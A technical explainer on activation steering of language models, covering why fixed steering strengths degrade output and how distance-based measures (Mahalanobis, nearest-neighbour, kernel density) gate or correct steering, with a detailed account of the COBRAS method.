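# Using distance from known activations to decide when and how strongly to steer a language model

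## Activation steering and why a fixed strength fails

Activation steering techniques control a large language model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it runs. They don't change the model's weights or the prompt. Researchers have used them to make models more truthful or less toxic, to strengthen or remove refusals, and to give a model a particular personality. Most versions apply the same change at the same strength to every input. But a strength that barely affects the answer to one prompt can ruin the answer to another, so some newer methods compare the model's activations with a collection of known activations to set the strength or repair its effects.

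### Adding a direction to an activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Current models are mostly transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes a rescaled copy of that vector, computes an update from it and the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to the stream. The vector's value at a given layer is the token's activation there, and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector inserted at a middle layer remains part of the sum after the last layer.

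The basic edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The usual recipe for v needs contrastive data, meaning one set of examples with the wanted behaviour and one without. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, give the example of honesty: the prompt asks whether the sky is often blue, one copy ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher runs both copies through the model, records the activation at the answer token, repeats this over a few hundred questions, and subtracts the mean of the "without" activations from the mean of the "with" activations. This is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the standard baseline in the field. It relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts approximately as directions, so that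 moving along the direction brings out more of the concept.

### Too little and too much

Plain CAA uses the same α for every prompt and token. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways this goes wrong. If the edit is too weak for the input (under-steering), the behaviour does not appear. If the edit is so strong that it pushes the activation outside the range normally associated with the behaviour (over-steering), the text becomes implausible or collapses.

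*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates collapse with a request for a restaurant review that the steered model answers with "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". The sentiment is positive, but the text is no longer a review. Xu and colleagues measure sentiment and coherence separately, using the probabilities the model gives to a matched pair of answers, one positive and one negative. The log-ratio of the two probabilities is the model's preference for the concept. Their sum, which they call utility, is the probability that the model produces either of these well-formed answers. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rises roughly linearly at small strengths, then flattens. Utility peaks near zero strength and declines as steering gets stronger in either direction. Once preference flattens, more strength barely increases it and can still reduce competence.

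Xu and colleagues explain the decline by proposing that activations from ordinary inputs lie near a thin region of the space, the manifold, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it from this region. Their analysis assumes this explanation. They model the loss of validity as a function of steering strength, and the resulting curves fit the measurements well, but this does not by itself show that distance from the manifold causes the decline. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides slightly more direct evidence, because it tracks how far the activations of Qwen3.6-27B move. Under a uniform fixed coefficient, the displacement grows with the coefficient, cross-entropy (the average surprise of the text to a language model) rises at the higher settings, and a judge model scores the answers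 as less coherent. However, a large α could cause both the displacement and the incoherence without one causing the other.

Steering can greatly reduce coherence, and the loss varies between answers and models. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a feature-steering method cut judged coherence on Llama-8B from 4.57 to 2.24 on a five-point scale, while prompting for the same behaviour did not reduce it. The steered answers ranged over the whole scale, with a median near 2, so the same method left some answers intact and badly degraded most. Llama-70B's coherence fell less, from 4.95 to 3.89.

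*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same unevenness across models when CAA is used to reduce toxicity. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose only slightly on LLaMA3.1-8B, from 18.6 to 19.6, but on Falcon-7B it rose from 15.4 to 75.6. CAA also gave Falcon the lowest toxicity of any method tested, so ranking by toxicity alone would put this badly degraded setting first. Steering also harmed performance on prompts that didn't need it. Several methods fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, lost accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects).

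### What the theory predicts as α grows

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of the steering strength α in a model simple enough to solve. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept. Each context has its own freely chosen vector h, and a single matrix turns h into token scores. The analysis assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal those in the data.

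Under these assumptions steering is a reweighting of the next-token probabilities. Let p(z) be the unsteered probability of token z after some prompt. Let M(z) be the token's log-odds: its average log-probability after the contexts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after those that do not. Then the steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

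A token's probability rises only while its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M, and that average increases as α grows. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise, peak and then fall, a pattern that Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a bump. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely. For example, suppose the concept is joy and the vocabulary has three words, with an M of −1 for "fine", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

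| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about α = 1.7, and by α = 4 the model almost always outputs "ecstatic". With a more cheerful prompt, the three words start at probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the peak for "happy" moves to α = 1.0. The right strength has fallen by about 40%, although the model, the vector and the concept are the same. The general theorem includes the same dependence on the prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues take it as a reason to choose α separately for each prompt.

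They also derive how two other quantities change with the steering strength α. The total probability of the target concept rises in an S-shape. Cross-entropy on the training data follows a U-shape around α = 0, and for small α it grows as α² times half the average variance of M. Because there is no linear term, a very small edit barely increases cross-entropy, but no small edit improves the model's predictions on average over ordinary text. This is a reason not to steer prompts that don't need it.

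Unlike the toy model, real transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the final scores. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than the original activation, so the rescaled stream approaches the direction of v. In the limit, the model produces the same next-token distribution for every prompt.

The shapes hold up fairly well in real models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, towards twelve concepts such as joy, evil and lying. They found the bumps and, on a million tokens of web text, the U-shaped cross-entropy, which levels off at large α as the limit implies. The S-curve for the concept was less regular. At some strengths the output was mostly punctuation, and in one case the judge model had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Steering at early layers gave messier results throughout. The theory is therefore a good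 guide to the general effects of steering, but it does not give a value of α for a given prompt.

### Why tuning α does not settle the matter

A fixed strength fails partly because activations have very different lengths at different layers and in different models, so α = 5 can be trivial in one place and overwhelming in another. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) therefore set α as a multiple of the length of the activation they are editing. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) do something similar with the average length, and note that the added vector often has to be as long as the activation or longer. Adding a vector that long changes the activation substantially. If the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original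 activation and is about 41% longer.

Scaling by length makes strengths comparable between layers and models, but two prompts that need very different strengths will usually still get almost the same one. Dalili and colleagues measured activation lengths at the last prompt token on TruthfulQA and found that, within a layer, they typically vary by only 2.5% to 7.3% around their mean.

The other common remedy is to search for a suitable α. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a typical search, which starts with α between 0 and 10, tries the midpoint, scores the coherence of the outputs, and halves the interval until the average coherence meets a target. This is a sensible way to compare methods at equal quality, but the target applies only to the average, and an average of 4 out of 5 can include many answers that score 1.

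Steering can also make the wanted answer less likely, and no positive α will fix that. Braun and colleagues tested CAA on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama2-7B Chat, mostly at a multiplier of 1, and this happened for about a third of the samples. The share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst. Increasing the strength on such a sample would presumably make things worse. The failures were more common where the individual "with minus without" differences pointed in scattered directions, which suggests that some behaviours have no single direction to find. The experiment covers one older model and one question format, so the exact share may not apply in other settings. In a review of earlier work in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) notes that steering vectors also transfer poorly to contexts unlike the ones they came from.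 An adaptive method can set α to zero where a vector works badly, but changing the strength does not correct the vector's direction.

### Familiar compared with what

If the right steering strength depends on the activation, the method must measure some property of the activation, and one candidate is how unusual it is. In an online forum discussion of steering vectors, a commenter suggested fitting a Gaussian to the model's activations and allowing only steered activations that have high likelihood under it. For a Gaussian, high likelihood means low Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the mean with each direction scaled by how much the data vary along it. Another participant asked how anyone could know that an activation was on the manifold, and why staying there was so important. People constantly give models new inputs, including deliberate attacks, and those inputs are real however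 unusual their activations look.

Any such distance must be measured from a reference set of stored activations. Calling this set "the training distribution" is ambiguous, because the phrase can refer to three different collections.

- **The contrastive data.** These are the examples, with and without the behaviour, from which someone fitted the steering method. Dalili and colleagues measure against them in their method, COBRAS. Being far away means that the fitting data contain little or nothing like this prompt.
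- **Activations that go with the target behaviour.** Vogels and colleagues use prompts on which the model already behaves as wanted. Being far away means that the activation does not look like those of a model about to behave that way.
- **Natural activations.** These are what the model produces from ordinary text with no intervention. Luo and colleagues collected one billion of them from web pages. Being far away means that the model rarely or never gets into this state by itself.

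The same activation can be near one collection and far from another, so a claim that an edit "stays in distribution" means little unless its author says which collection is meant. If a steering vector was fitted on TruthfulQA, for example, an arithmetic problem will produce an activation that is far from the contrastive data but natural for the model. When the model is about to repeat a popular myth, its activation is close to the contrastive data, because half of those data are similar examples. That activation may well be far from the truthful examples, which is why someone wants to steer it. An activation steered with an enormous α will probably be far from the contrastive data, the truthful examples and the model's natural activations.

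### What to do about a large distance

The methods also differ in how they use the measurement. COBRAS measures distance before editing, at the last token of the prompt, and multiplies the intervention by a gate between 0 and 1 that weakens it when the prompt is unfamiliar. In-Distribution Steering uses the position the activation would have after the edit, and limits the strength so that the result stays familiar. It doesn't steer less just because an activation starts far from the target behaviour, since the edit is meant to close that gap. The forum suggestion also limits the strength this way, but compares the result with all the model's activations. Luo and colleagues apply the full steering vector, then use a network that has learned what natural activations look like to shift the result back towards them. This network replaces an explicit distance measure.

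When an activation is far from all known activations, a gate reduces the steering and leaves the activation where it is, whereas a correction moves it. Gating is reasonable if the model is still working properly and the steering vector is unreliable there, while correction is reasonable if the activation is already damaged, most likely by the steering itself.

Confusing the gate with the correction would cause problems. A correction that runs on a rare but legitimate prompt may remove the information that made the prompt rare. A gate that first reads the activation after an over-strong edit can prevent further steering, but the damage from that edit stays in the residual stream. A system could sensibly use both, with the gate reading the prompt's activation before any edit and the correction acting on the steered activation, each with its own reference set.

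## How distance from a reference set is measured

An activation can be near a reference set by one distance measure and far from it by another. Steering methods take their measures from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. Researchers did much of this work on image classifiers before anyone applied it to language models.

### Mahalanobis distance

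Ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the mean treats all directions alike. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a shift that is routine in one direction can be extraordinary in another. Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the mean of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. Suppose the mean is 0 and the variances are 1 horizontally and 100 vertically, with no correlation. The points (4,0) and (0,8) are at Euclidean distances of 4 and 8 from the mean. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation (1 and 10) gives Mahalanobis distances of 4 and 0.8, so (4,0) is unusual for the reference set and (0,8) is typical, even though (0,8) is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance.

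In general, the directions of high and low variance don't line up with the coordinate axes. Vogels and colleagues handle this by factorising Σ into LLᵀ, which turns the formula into the length of L⁻¹(x − μ). After multiplication by L⁻¹, the reference data vary equally in every direction, so Euclidean distance works.

Computing the distance is easy. *TrustMix* (2026) notes that Σ is inverted once per model, after which each new activation takes about one matrix multiplication. Estimating Σ is harder. For Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, and in one setup Dalili and colleagues had 1,311 activations with the wanted behaviour and 1,672 without. These points span at most 2,982 dimensions, so a covariance matrix fitted to all of them would have zero variance in more than 1,100 directions and no inverse.

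There are several ways around this problem. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, which gives every direction some variance. *Igeood* (2022) describes using a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with no variance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) drops the correlations and keeps one standard deviation per coordinate.

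The best-known early version for neural networks is in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which fits a Gaussian to the activations of each training class at each layer, then measures an input's distance to the closest class. Prompts usually have no class labels, so recent work on language models often fits a single Gaussian to the whole reference set. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) fits one to the final-layer activations of safe conversations and uses it to help flag misbehaviour. Barkley and colleagues first average the activations over all tokens of an utterance.

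Allowing for variance, as Mahalanobis distance does, can help a lot. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones using text-embedding vectors. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic text above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Euclidean distance from the mean of the safe texts reached 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

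A large distance may only mean that an input is rare in general. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a correction, relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the input's distance to a second Gaussian fitted to a broad general corpus.

The more basic weakness of Mahalanobis distance is that it treats the reference set as Gaussian. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that points at the same Mahalanobis distance are equally common in the data. Suppose a reference set has two tight clusters of equal size, at (−5,0) and (5,0). Its mean is the empty midpoint, which has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while every member of the set is at least about 1 away. A steering method that relied on this distance could move an activation into the gap and treat it as completely familiar.

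### Nearest-neighbour distance

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about the shape of the data. The method stores the whole reference set, computes the distance from the new activation to every member, and takes the k-th smallest:

$$r_k(x)=\lVert x-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest member. In the two-cluster example, the nearest neighbour of the midpoint is about 5 away, and a point inside either cluster has neighbours close by.

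In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) argued for nearest-neighbour distance using tests on images. A statistical test showed that an image classifier's features did not follow a Gaussian, even within one class. They then set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured what share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. With a standard classifier of small photographs, the average over five test sets was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, but two sets on which it accepted 68% and 84% raised its average. The results favour nearest neighbours as the safer choice when nobody knows what the unusual inputs will look like, but don't show that it is always better.

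Measuring distance to stored activations requires memory to hold them and time to search them. This hardly matters for the reference sets in steering papers, since 1,672 Llama activations take up about 27 megabytes. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even over billions of stored items.

The choice of k matters more. With k = 1, a single stray activation in the reference set makes any activation near it look familiar. A large k can make legitimate prompts look distant. If k is 32 and the set contains only ten examples of a legitimate kind of prompt, the 32nd neighbour of another prompt of that kind has to be a different kind of prompt, which is likely to be farther away. Dalili and colleagues use k = 32 in one version of their gate, and measure distance only to the examples without the wanted behaviour.

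### Kernel density

A kernel density estimate adds up contributions from all the reference activations, with closer ones counting for more:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,h_i)^2}{2b}\right)$$

This leaves out a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. Here hᵢ is a reference activation, d is the chosen distance, and the bandwidth b controls how quickly a reference activation's contribution fades with distance. The square root of b is the kernel's width, in the same units as distance. A low density means the activation is far from the set. Each query takes about as much computation as a nearest-neighbour search, because both need the distance to every member of the set.

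The result depends heavily on the width, as the two clusters show.

| Measure | At a cluster's centre | At the empty midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | about 0 | about 5 |
| Kernel density, width 1 | 0.50 | 0.000004 |
| Kernel density, width 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With a width of 1, the estimated density is correctly low at the midpoint between the clusters. A width of 10 blurs the clusters together, so the midpoint wrongly gets a high density, as it does with a single Gaussian. If the width is much too small, every new activation gets a density near zero, even an ordinary one.

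Ganguly and colleagues trace density modelling for this purpose back to Bishop's 1994 work. They note that its main problem is that density models can give unfamiliar inputs high likelihoods in high-dimensional spaces. Barkley and colleagues avoid estimating a density in thousands of dimensions. One of their detectors uses a small neural network to reduce each activation to a single number, then fits a kernel density to those numbers.

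COBRAS also builds its support score from kernels. It computes one weighted kernel sum over the examples with the wanted behaviour and another over the examples without it, using weights learned when fitting the steering method. It then multiplies the two sums and takes the negative logarithm, so a higher score u(x) means less support. Because the sums are multiplied, an activation counts as well supported only if it is reasonably close to both groups.

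Dalili and colleagues prove that as the bandwidth b shrinks, 2b·u(x) approaches the squared distance to the nearest member of one group plus the squared distance to the nearest member of the other. The bandwidth they use is already close to this limit, at one sixteenth of the median distance from a contrastive example to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If a prompt's closest example lies at that median distance, an example 1% farther away contributes about 8% as much as the closest one, before weighting. In practice, the support score therefore depends almost entirely on a few nearest neighbours.

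### Thousands of dimensions

All of these measures work less well in high dimensions. If points have independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, their distances from the mean in two dimensions average 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.66, so some points are clearly closer than others. In 4,096 dimensions, the average is 64, but the standard deviation is only about 0.7. The distance between two random points is about 90, with a standard deviation of about 1, so a point's nearest neighbour is only slightly closer than its farthest.

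Real data show the same pattern. Ganguly and colleagues measured 10,000 safe texts in a 1,024-dimensional embedding and found that they lay in a thin shell around the mean, with distances that closely followed the theoretical curve. Feng and colleagues report typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 for their conversations, as expected with thousands of dimensions.

Combining all directions into one distance can hide an anomaly. Suppose an activation is four standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in the other 4,095. It is clearly unusual in that one direction, but this raises the expected total distance only from 64 to about 64.1, an increase of less than a fifth of the normal variation. Mahalanobis distance doesn't help, because after rescaling it gives every direction the same weight, including the many unrelated to the anomaly.

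A very small distance is also suspicious. In this example, almost no real points lie near the mean, although the density is highest there. An activation at distance 5 would be much stranger than one at 65, but a detector that flags only large distances would miss it.

Vogels and colleagues therefore reduce the dimensions first, with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. They keep the first few directions and describe each activation by its position along them. If they keep 50, the covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries instead of more than 8 million, and a few hundred examples are enough to invert it.

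Vogels and colleagues fit the PCA jointly to examples with and without the target behaviour. They argue that it keeps the two groups separate if the difference between them accounts for more variance than the differences within them. This condition plausibly holds for a behaviour that changes the activation a lot, but it isn't guaranteed. In the first example above, PCA with one component would keep the vertical direction and discard the horizontal one. The distance of (0,8) would stay at 0.8, while the distance of (4,0), the point that is actually unusual, would fall to 0.

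*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* examines how a language model's activation at the last prompt token changes from one layer to the next, and reports that the most telling anomalies appear in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs. PCA tends to discard this kind of variation. The part of a steering vector that lies in the discarded directions can also grow without changing the measured distance. PCA is therefore reasonable for judging whether an activation resembles a particular group, but risky for detecting anomalies of any kind.

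### Comparing directions by angle

Some methods ignore an activation's length and compare only its direction. They scale each activation to length 1, which places it on a sphere, and measure the angle between two activations:

$$d_S(x,y)=\arccos(x^\top y)$$

For vectors scaled to unit length, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This distance increases with the angle, so Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank the neighbours in the same order. If the two measures rank the original, unscaled activations differently, it is because cosine distance ignores their lengths.

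An angle ignores the lengths of activations, which is justified if lengths vary little within a layer. Dalili and colleagues measured the lengths at the last token for 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, in eight models, and computed the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each layer. After the first three layers it was at most 0.085 in their four main models and at most 0.146 across all eight. In the first three layers it reached 0.165. Lengths therefore distinguish TruthfulQA examples poorly, and discarding them loses little. The check covered only TruthfulQA, so an arithmetic problem or an attack could still produce activations of a different length, and an angle would not reflect that difference.

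The same team also replaced angles with Euclidean distances throughout COBRAS on Llama-3.1-8B. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative fell slightly, from 63.6% to 61.5%. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 49.5% to 15.1%, because the Euclidean gate allowed much more steering. The swap changed the steering rule as well as the gate's distance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, but the results suggest that angles separated these mathematics prompts from TruthfulQA more reliably.

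### From a distance to a decision

A Mahalanobis distance of 70 means nothing until one knows what is normal. The usual solution is to compute the same score for activations known to be familiar and see where the new one ranks. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets out the steps for nearest neighbours:

1. Compute the k-th-neighbour distance for each member of the reference set.
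2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%, and take the distance that 95% of the members fall below.
4. Treat any new activation beyond that distance as out-of-distribution.

Vogels and colleagues use the 95th percentile for their Mahalanobis distances. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that it flags 1% of safe, familiar conversations. COBRAS keeps the percentile itself. For each prompt it calculates

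$$r(x)=\frac{\text{number of reference prompts with a score below } u(x)}{\text{number of reference prompts}}$$

and uses r(x) to set the strength of the gate. No step needs examples of unusual inputs, which is convenient because nobody can collect them all in advance.

The percentile threshold should come from activations that were not used to fit the distance measure. With nearest neighbours, a stored activation's closest match is itself, at distance 0, so the calculation has to exclude that match. The error is easier to miss with Mahalanobis distance. A Gaussian fitted to 2,000 activations in 1,000 dimensions gives those activations an average squared distance of about 1,000, but new activations from the same source average about 2,000. A threshold based on the fitted activations would reject nearly all the new ones.

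The false-alarm rate holds only for inputs like those in the calibration set. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them through a monitor that combined a safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance. The threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this to 7.6%, presumably because they added variance in the directions that Swahili text occupies.

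AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, without fixing a threshold. Barkley and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance on activations from Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.903 at picking out requests unlike those in the reference set, and 0.951 at telling film reviews from other kinds of text.

A value below 0.5 means that the score ranks the wrong way round. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, fitted a Mahalanobis distance to harmless texts, using nine features that summarise how activations change across the layers of a small Qwen model. On a hate-speech dataset the distance scored 0.444, although a simple classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.644 with the same features. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. The hateful texts had a more distant centre but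 formed a tighter group, and their smaller spread outweighed the extra distance. Reversing the score would correct the ranking here but make it wrong for spam and jailbreak prompts, which the distance ranked in the right direction.

### Matching position, format and length

A percentile is meaningful only if the reference and test activations come from the same place in the text. An activation at an answer token differs from one at the end of a question, even when the topic is the same. Vogels and colleagues avoid this mismatch by taking all their reference activations from prompts.

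Dalili and colleagues calibrated their nearest-neighbour gate on complete question-and-answer pairs but applied it at the last token of the prompt, before any answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the typical TruthfulQA prompt landed at the 96th percentile, even though the calibration pairs came from TruthfulQA. The typical GSM8K prompt landed at the 99.2nd, so only a narrow range of thresholds could separate the two. The support score in COBRAS avoids this mismatch by using reference activations from the last prompt token.

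Barkley and colleagues found a similar effect in a detector they had calibrated on whole utterances. Its scores were unstable on the first few tokens of a new utterance. Similarly, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports better results in robot-control models from using a separate Mahalanobis distance for each token position.

Differences in prompt format can also make a detector look better than it is. On Llama-3.1-8B, the support score separated TruthfulQA from two other sets of factual questions with AUROCs of 0.838 and 0.899, and from GSM8K and MMLU with AUROCs of 0.978 and 1.000. The two factual sets used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, whereas the GSM8K and MMLU prompts began with worked examples. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect scores reflect the change in format as well as task.

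Length can have the same effect. Saghir tested another score, based on how activations spread and drift across layers. It detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530, barely better than guessing, when he compared spam only with ordinary messages of similar length.

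## Weakening steering on prompts unlike the fitting data

A steering method fitted on questions about common myths is not useful on an arithmetic problem and may ruin the answer. A distance-based gate weakens the steering on prompts unlike the fitting data. Dalili and colleagues tested two such gates with COBRAS. One uses a support score that comes from fitting COBRAS, and the other uses a nearest-neighbour distance and works with any steering method. The July 2026 version of their paper relied on the nearest-neighbour gate, and the October revision made the support gate the main one.

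### Matching undesired activations with desired ones

COBRAS starts from two groups of activations, one desired and one undesired. For truthfulness, these are taken at the ends of question-and-answer pairs in TruthfulQA, with true answers giving the desired group and false answers the undesired one. COBRAS scales every activation to length 1, so that it lies on a sphere, and works out how to turn the whole undesired group into the desired one. CAA would instead subtract one group's mean from the other's.

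The mathematical tool is called a Schrödinger bridge. Particles that start at the undesired activations and wander randomly over the sphere are unlikely to end up distributed like the desired activations. If they do, the bridge is the most probable way they got there.

To compute it, COBRAS first builds a table with a row for each undesired example and a column for each desired one. The entry for undesired example j and desired example i is the share of the total weight that travels from j to i:

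$$\pi_{ji}=\phi_j\,\psi_i\,e^{-c_{ji}},\qquad c_{ji}=\frac{d_S(h_j^-,h_i^+)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here h⁻ and h⁺ are undesired and desired activations, d_S is the angle between them, and σ sets the scale on which an angle counts as large. Pairs separated by a large angle get little weight because c is large for them. The potentials φ and ψ make all rows add up to the same total, and likewise all columns, so each undesired example sends out an equal share of the weight and each desired example receives an equal share. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds φ and ψ by correcting the rows, then the columns, and repeating. COBRAS does this five times.

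Requiring equal totals prevents all the weight from going to one desired point. For example, on a line instead of a sphere, suppose the undesired points are at 0 and 1, the desired points are at 2 and 4, and σ = 1. The point at 2 is the closest desired point to both undesired ones, so a nearest-neighbour rule would send all the weight there. With equal totals, the point at 0 sends 73% of its weight to 2 and 27% to 4, and the point at 1 does the reverse.

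### From the matching to a steering direction

The potentials give a direction at every point x on the sphere, which Dalili and colleagues call the steering field:

$$v(x)=\sum_i w_i^+(x)\,\log_x(h_i^+)\;-\;\sum_j w_j^-(x)\,\log_x(h_j^-)$$

The symbol logₓ(h) stands for an arrow that starts at x, points along the sphere towards h, and is as long as the angle between them. The first sum therefore pulls the activation towards desired examples, and the second pushes it away from undesired ones. The weights in each sum add up to 1 and combine the potentials with a kernel that favours examples close to x.

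To steer one token, COBRAS takes these steps:

1. Scale the activation to length 1.
2. Compute v(x) and scale it to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Move along the sphere in that direction by T·s·g/K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K moves, usually 10.
5. Restore the activation's original length.

T is the steering strength, s is the alignment coefficient, and g is the gate. Both s and g can only reduce the movement. When both are 1, a T of 0.65 turns the activation by at most 0.65 radians, or about 37 degrees.

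Someone still has to choose T for each model. Without a gate, the best T on TruthfulQA was about 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 for Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, and larger values often made the answers worse. Taking ten small moves instead of one raised Llama's score from 64.6% to 68.5%, but Mistral's only from 64.6% to 65.0%.

The steering direction depends less on the individual examples than the formula suggests. At each move, COBRAS sets the kernel's bandwidth to the squared distance of the farthest example in the group. The kernel then takes values only between 0.61 and 1, so the closest example gets at most 1.65 times the kernel weight of the farthest. When Dalili and colleagues gave all examples equal weight, Llama's TruthfulQA score fell from 63.6% to 62.9%, which is within the variation between runs. With equal weights, the field is close to a spherical version of CAA's difference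 of means.

### Why the direction needs a separate check

Dalili and colleagues show that several steering methods, including CAA, do the same thing under different assumptions. They move an activation uphill on

$$\log\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}$$

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the desired and undesired activations. If both groups are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the uphill direction is the same everywhere and equals the difference of means, which is CAA's steering vector. COBRAS follows the same ratio in the limiting case where the transport costs approach zero.

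The ratio of desired to undesired density does not show how much data supports it. If the desired density at some point is 10⁻⁵⁰ and the undesired density is 10⁻⁶⁰, the ratio is 10¹⁰, even though neither group has any examples nearby. A method based on the ratio will steer an arithmetic prompt as strongly as a question about a myth.

The support score uses the product of two such quantities instead of their ratio:

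$$u(x)=-\log\big[\hat\psi(x)\,\hat\phi(x)\big]$$

Here ψ̂(x) is the weighted kernel sum over desired examples, and φ̂(x) is the sum over undesired ones. In the theory of Schrödinger bridges, their product is the density of the travelling particles at x. A high u(x) therefore means that particles rarely pass through x on their way from one group to the other.

COBRAS computes the steering field with a wide kernel, so every example contributes to it. It computes the support score with a much narrower kernel, which makes the support gate close to a nearest-neighbour test against both groups.

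### The support gate

The gate depends on r(x), the fraction of reference prompts with a lower support score than the new prompt:

$$g=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1-r(x)}{1-p}\right)$$

where p, the coverage, is the share of reference prompts that should get full steering. Beyond that percentile the gate falls in a straight line to zero.

| Percentile r(x) | Gate at p = 0.7 | Gate at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
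| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A prompt that scores higher than every reference prompt gets no steering. COBRAS computes the gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and uses the same value for every token of the reply.

The gate also weakens steering on some prompts that the method was built for. If new TruthfulQA questions score like the reference prompts, their percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average gate is (1 + p)/2. For Llama, with p = 0.7, the expected average is 0.85, and the measured average was 0.851. The calibration therefore works as intended, but it reduces steering on familiar questions by 15% on average.

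### The alignment coefficient is a different factor

The alignment coefficient s depends on the activation's direction, whereas g depends on how close the activation is to known examples. COBRAS compares the activation with the direction from the undesired mean to the desired mean and makes s smaller when the two are more closely aligned, so an activation that already points the desired way gets less steering. A parameter κ sets how strongly s depends on this alignment, and at κ = 0 every activation gets s = 1/2.

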